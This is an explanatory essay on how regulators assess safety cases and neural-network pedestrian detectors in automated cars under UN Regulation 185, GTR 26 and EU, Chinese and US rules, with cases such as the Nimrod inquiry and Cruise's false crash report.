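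The computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby proposed Assurance 2.0 in 2020, which concerns the quality of the reasoning in a safety case. Engineers build the argument from a few standard kinds of step and write down what each step assumes. They also look for defeaters, which are specific reasons why a claim might be false. One defeater in the table is that the people who labelled the recordings overlooked the same pedestrians as the network. Engineers could answer it by relabelling a sample with a thermal camera. If they cannot answer a defeater, they have to change the case or justify accepting the doubt.

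The method also measures the strength of evidence by how much more likely it would be if the claim were true than if it were false. A channel that misses one pedestrian in 100,000 has a 55% chance of completing 60,000 encounters without a miss, whereas one that misses one in 10,000 has a chance of about 0.25%. Such a run is therefore more than 200 times as likely with the better channel. A tidy heat map over a pedestrian is much weaker evidence. If 90% of good detectors and 80% of bad ones produce such maps, seeing one barely helps to distinguish them.

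### How a safety case can mislead

The people who write a safety case usually want the product approved, and they choose what goes into it. Suppose an inadequate detector has a 5% chance of passing its final test by luck. If the company retrains it 14 times without improving it, and tests each version on fresh data, it has about an even chance of at least one pass. An assessor who receives only that result will see nothing wrong. Teams can also change their limits. The SMIRK team relaxed its limit on repeated misses from 1% to 3%, but published enough for readers to notice. To detect either practice in a commercial case, an assessor needs the limits that the company set before testing and a list of every test it ran.

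The best-documented failure of a safety case comes from aviation. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had completed the aircraft's safety case with the Ministry of Defence the previous year. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the people involved had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because it had flown for 30 years. BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified when it presented its work as complete. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the work without properly reading the reports.

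The team that wrote the Nimrod safety case already believed the aircraft was safe and treated the case as paperwork, so they did not test their most important assumption. A robotaxi company with millions of crash-free miles could make the same mistake. Uber's protection against software errors in Tempe depended on the untested assumption that an operator would watch the road.

An assessor may also lack information. After a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in October 2023, the company's first written report to NHTSA left out the dragging. Cruise later admitted submitting a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. The agency could obtain video of a crash in a public street, but an outsider would find it much harder to discover that a company had withheld an unfavourable test result.

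The problem grows when one company supplies the driving system and another builds the car. A carmaker that cannot inspect the training data cannot defend the part of the safety case that depends on them. In October 2026, Britain and its vehicle approval agency presented a paper with initial thoughts on approving such systems separately from the vehicle. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that summarises UN vehicle documents, the paper lists fewer repeated assessments as a benefit, and suppliers withholding information and unclear legal responsibility as difficulties.

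### The status of the two UN rules

The UN's vehicle forum adopted two sets of rules for automated driving on 24 June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). The two sets share most of their technical content but have different legal force.

Regulation 185 comes under a 1958 agreement whose members approve vehicles before sale and recognise each other's approvals. The United Nations notified the members of the regulation on 30 July 2026 and still calls the text a draft. If more than one-fifth of the members object within six months, the regulation fails. Otherwise it takes effect in late January 2027, except in countries that have objected or have said they will not apply it yet. As of early December 2026, no authority can grant an approval under it.

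Global Technical Regulation 26 comes under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, China and Canada. It does not bind manufacturers until a country writes it into national law. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each member is expected to start a process for adopting all or part of the regulation, and must notify the forum in writing if it concludes it cannot.

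### An application under Regulation 185

Suppose Regulation 185 takes effect and the robotaxi company applies to a national approval authority. The authority first examines the company's safety management system, which covers how it identifies risks, assigns responsibility and learns from failures. This audit can expose a company that has no procedure for retesting a network after an update, but it can also become merely a check that documents exist. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a July 2026 proposal to change the draft guidance on staff competence would delete the expectation that companies actively develop competence through structured training, and focus instead on whether they keep up-to-date training plans. An auditor could then confirm that a plan exists without learning whether the engineers can recognise a biased test set.

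The company must also test the system in simulation, on a track and on real roads. Inside Global Tech (2026), a blog by the law firm Covington, says that regulators will audit the manufacturer's analysis of scenarios to check that it covers reasonably foreseeable conditions. The draft guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), includes a framework for judging whether a simulation is credible. For the pedestrian detector, the company might stage the same encounters on a track and in its simulator. If the simulated car detects a dummy at 45 m and the real car at 38 m, the simulator overstates the detection distance by 7 m, and the assessor should disregard any simulated encounter that the car passed with less than 7 m to spare.

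The safety case brings this evidence together, and the authority can run its own tests to confirm parts of it. These tests are most useful where the argument is weakest. An assessor who noticed the doubtful 5% in the robotaxi's safety case would put dummies in dark clothing behind parked vans in the rain, because these conditions are most likely to make both channels fail.

The car also needs a data recorder. Under recommendations to the UN group, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, it would store the time of events such as activation, leaving the ODD and fallback manoeuvres, as well as a continuous record of the car's motion and sensor information around a collision. This would show whether the system was driving and when it braked. Investigators in Tempe also needed the system's changing labels and predicted paths, which such a recorder might not store. The authority should therefore check that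 the company keeps these internal outputs.

After approval, the company has to monitor its cars and report safety events. According to Consumer Reports, the draft global regulation combines prompt notification of critical events with periodic reports on broader trends. Consumer Reports wants American crash reports to include the miles driven with the system active, whether the car had left its ODD, and whether remote staff were assisting it.

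The European Commission has tested possible warning indicators on recordings of American drivers that include 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary of the results, distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883 and time to collision scored 0.832, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. These drivers were human, so the indicators still need testing on automated cars, whose errors may give less warning.

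#### Who checks the checker

GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group as saying that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass or fail criteria, so the result depends heavily on the assessor's skill. At a meeting in January 2026, Switzerland asked whether the competence requirements for approval authorities also apply to countries that receive a vehicle approved elsewhere. Britain replied that they apply only to the authority that grants the approval. A manufacturer can therefore choose where to apply, and a mistake by one inexperienced authority can put a dangerous car on the roads of many countries.

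The text of Regulation 185 also needs work. Britain reported in September 2026 that some requirements have no provision for assessing them and that some assessment provisions match no requirement. An authority that finds such a gap must decide for itself what evidence is enough. A successor to the drafting group holds its first meeting in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026 and has until January 2029 to propose amendments. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, a statement from the international motoring federation, treats the rules as the start of a regulatory framework, not definitive validation of the technology.

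### What the rules require of neural networks

The UN rules regulate the driving system and its manufacturer but do not prescribe how the system works internally. Siddartha Khastgir, who leads research on safe autonomy at Warwick, calls them technology neutral in the university's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026). The driving system must avoid collisions with relevant objects and obey traffic law, whether a neural network or hand-written code detects those objects. The published summaries of the rules include no minimum accuracy for a pedestrian detector, no required share of night images in its training data and no duty to explain its decisions.

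The draft global regulation does include a statement on AI, and associations of carmakers and suppliers asked for it to be clarified in December 2025, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2025). End-to-end systems are on the list of subjects for the next phase, and Japan's proposal on them belongs there. For now, a neural network has to satisfy these rules indirectly. If the company claims that its car avoids pedestrians, the assessor can demand the supporting evidence about data and robustness, but has to know enough to ask for it.

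A separate UN working group on AI is preparing a reference document for regulated safety systems in vehicles. The draft, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Reference Document for the use of Artificial Intelligence*, identifies seven risks that affect a system throughout its life. They include poor documentation and traceability, weak organisational governance, and a process that drifts from the one the company approved. Others concern the data, the design and training of the model, testing, and monitoring in use. For each risk, the draft gives examples of how to manage it, mostly from existing standards. The group has asked to deliver the document by June 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *AI informal group status report to WP.29*. A reference document could help an assessor who has never examined a training set, but it does not create an obligation.

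#### The Dutch proposal and the problem of updates

The Dutch proposal of October 2026 went to the same group. It would regulate a company's process instead of testing each AI product. Manufacturers would run an AI management system alongside their existing systems for safety, cybersecurity and software updates. The new system would draw on ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/IEC 42001, a general standard for managing AI. The proposal also aims to avoid requiring a new approval every time a company updates a model.

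That aim conflicts with the UN forum's earlier guidance. GlobalAutoRegs' *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024) summarises the recommendation that AI-related software updates should not significantly modify certified functions unless certification resumes. Retraining may alter any of a network's functions, so the company has to test the new version to learn whether the change is significant.

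If every retraining needed new approval, companies would update less often and leave known faults in their cars for longer. But if a company could release any model that met its own criteria, it would be judging its own work just when the old evidence stopped applying. Waymo approved a school-bus update through its own process, but its cars kept passing stopped buses. A workable compromise would let the company release an updated model without new approval if the model passed a fixed set of regression tests agreed with the authority and performed no worse for any group of road users. The company would also have to send the results to the authority. Any larger change, such as a new sensor or a new type of road, would reopen the safety case.

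### Rules in Europe, China and the United States

The European Union has had its own type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. The rules, published on EUR-Lex, set parameters for traffic scenarios and criteria for judging the manufacturer's safety concept and virtual test tools. They also specify which data the manufacturer must report from vehicles in use. Guidance from the European Commission (2025) covers the tests that the approval authority conducts itself. The EU combines a safety case with scenarios that are more detailed than those in the UN rules.

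The EU rules also give an indicative limit of one death in 10 million hours of operation for bringing such a system to market, although the manufacturer still defines its own acceptance criteria. At an average of 25 mph, this is one death in 250 million miles, or 0.4 per 100 million miles, a third of the American rate in 2024. Proving by driving that a system meets the limit would take about 30 million hours without a death, which is almost three and a half years of continuous driving by 1,000 cars. An assessor can still compare the limit with the failure rates in the safety case.

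The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, including requirements on data quality, robustness, documentation and human oversight. These do not apply directly to AI in type-approved vehicles, but the Commission must take them into account when it writes future vehicle rules. If the Commission puts them into vehicle law, carmakers could, for example, have to train a pedestrian detector on data that represent the people it will encounter.

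China has gone further in turning the global regulation into binding requirements. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it published its mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, on 30 July 2026. The standard applies to new types of vehicle from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later. It covers Level 3 systems, which may ask a person to take over, and Level 4 systems, which must cope without one. If the person does not respond, a Level 3 car must be able to change lanes on its way to a safe stop, and a tester can check this directly. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that the industry ministry plans domestic standards with more detailed technical requirements than the global text and stronger rules on training users.

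In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA acts mainly when it finds a defect or a breach of a standard. According to *Compliance Evidence in the Automotive Supply Chain* (2026), the risk of bad evidence under type approval is concentrated in the documents and tests before sale, while under self-certification it is concentrated in the reports that arrive afterwards. If a neural network has a rare fault, NHTSA may learn of it only after somebody has been hurt, although it can respond to evidence that no test before sale would have produced.

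NHTSA's current work on standards mostly adapts rules written for cars with drivers. By July 2026, it had proposed changes to the standards on gear controls and brakes. Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026) describes an October proposal to drop some requirements for manual lighting controls and to standardise optional cyan lamps that identify automated cars. In its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), the agency also asked for comments on exemptions for commercial deployment. These steps make it easier to sell a car without a steering wheel, but none of them requires a test of whether the car can detect pedestrians. NHTSA is also preparing guidance, but it would be voluntary.

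States fill part of the gap. California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and commercial deployment. In 2025, it proposed requiring applicants to submit a safety case and drive at least 50,000 miles in each testing phase. That mileage can expose frequent faults, but it provides almost no evidence about serious crashes, because human drivers would average only about 0.04 reported injuries over the same distance. The department's stronger power is to restrict or suspend permits. It suspended Cruise's within weeks of the dragging incident and later barred Waymo from freeways.

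### Safety cases against fixed tests

HORIBA MIRA rejected a prescriptive approval scheme for low-speed vehicles because the technology was changing quickly and no standard method of assurance existed. Both reasons apply even more to end-to-end driving. A test that scores a car's list of detected objects would be useless for a car that doesn't produce one, but a safety case can use whatever evidence suits the design.

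Fixed tests have the advantage that the public can read them and another laboratory can repeat them. UN Regulation 157, for example, requires an automated lane keeping system travelling at up to 60 km/h to avoid a pedestrian who crosses in full view at no more than 5 km/h. The result depends on whether the car hits the dummy, not on how persuasive the documentation is. All companies that pass have also met the same requirement, which isn't the case when each company defines "careful" for itself.

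Track tests cannot establish a miss rate as low as one in 20,000, because that would take about 60,000 runs without a failure. Companies can also prepare for a test they know in advance. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and run more cleanly during it, as American regulators revealed in 2015. A neural network could produce a similar effect without any dishonesty by the company. If its training images include many of the standard test dummy, it may learn to detect the dummy better than it detects people.

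Type approval by fixed tests has also suffered from unreliable evidence. In 2024, several Japanese carmakers admitted irregularities in their certification tests. *Compliance Evidence in the Automotive Supply Chain* reports that Japan's transport ministry responded by adding sample tests of production vehicles from April 2026. Automated cars need a similar check. The ministry can test a sample of brakes from the factory, but for a network it has to test the software version the cars are currently running.

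An approval authority should use fixed tests to reject cars, then use the safety case to decide on the rest. It could publish the type of test, such as a child stepping out from behind a vehicle, and the range of speeds, clothing, light and rain. It would then draw the actual cases at random, so that a company could prepare for the situation but not for the exact scene. If a car passed all 300 of 300 such cases, the authority could be 95% confident that it would fail fewer than 1% of the cases in that range. This result would be far too weak to show that the car is safe, but the tests would catch a detector that regularly misses children, even if the company's safety case were well argued.

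Regulation 185 leaves room for authorities to run confirmatory tests, but unless they agree on a common set, a car that would fail in one country could be approved in another and driven in both. The company would still have to argue that its system's failure rate is very low, because no authority can verify such low rates by testing. The authority should publish the main claims, limits and unresolved doubts in the safety case. Trade secrecy can justify withholding a network's design or training images, but not the number of pedestrians the company expects the network to miss.
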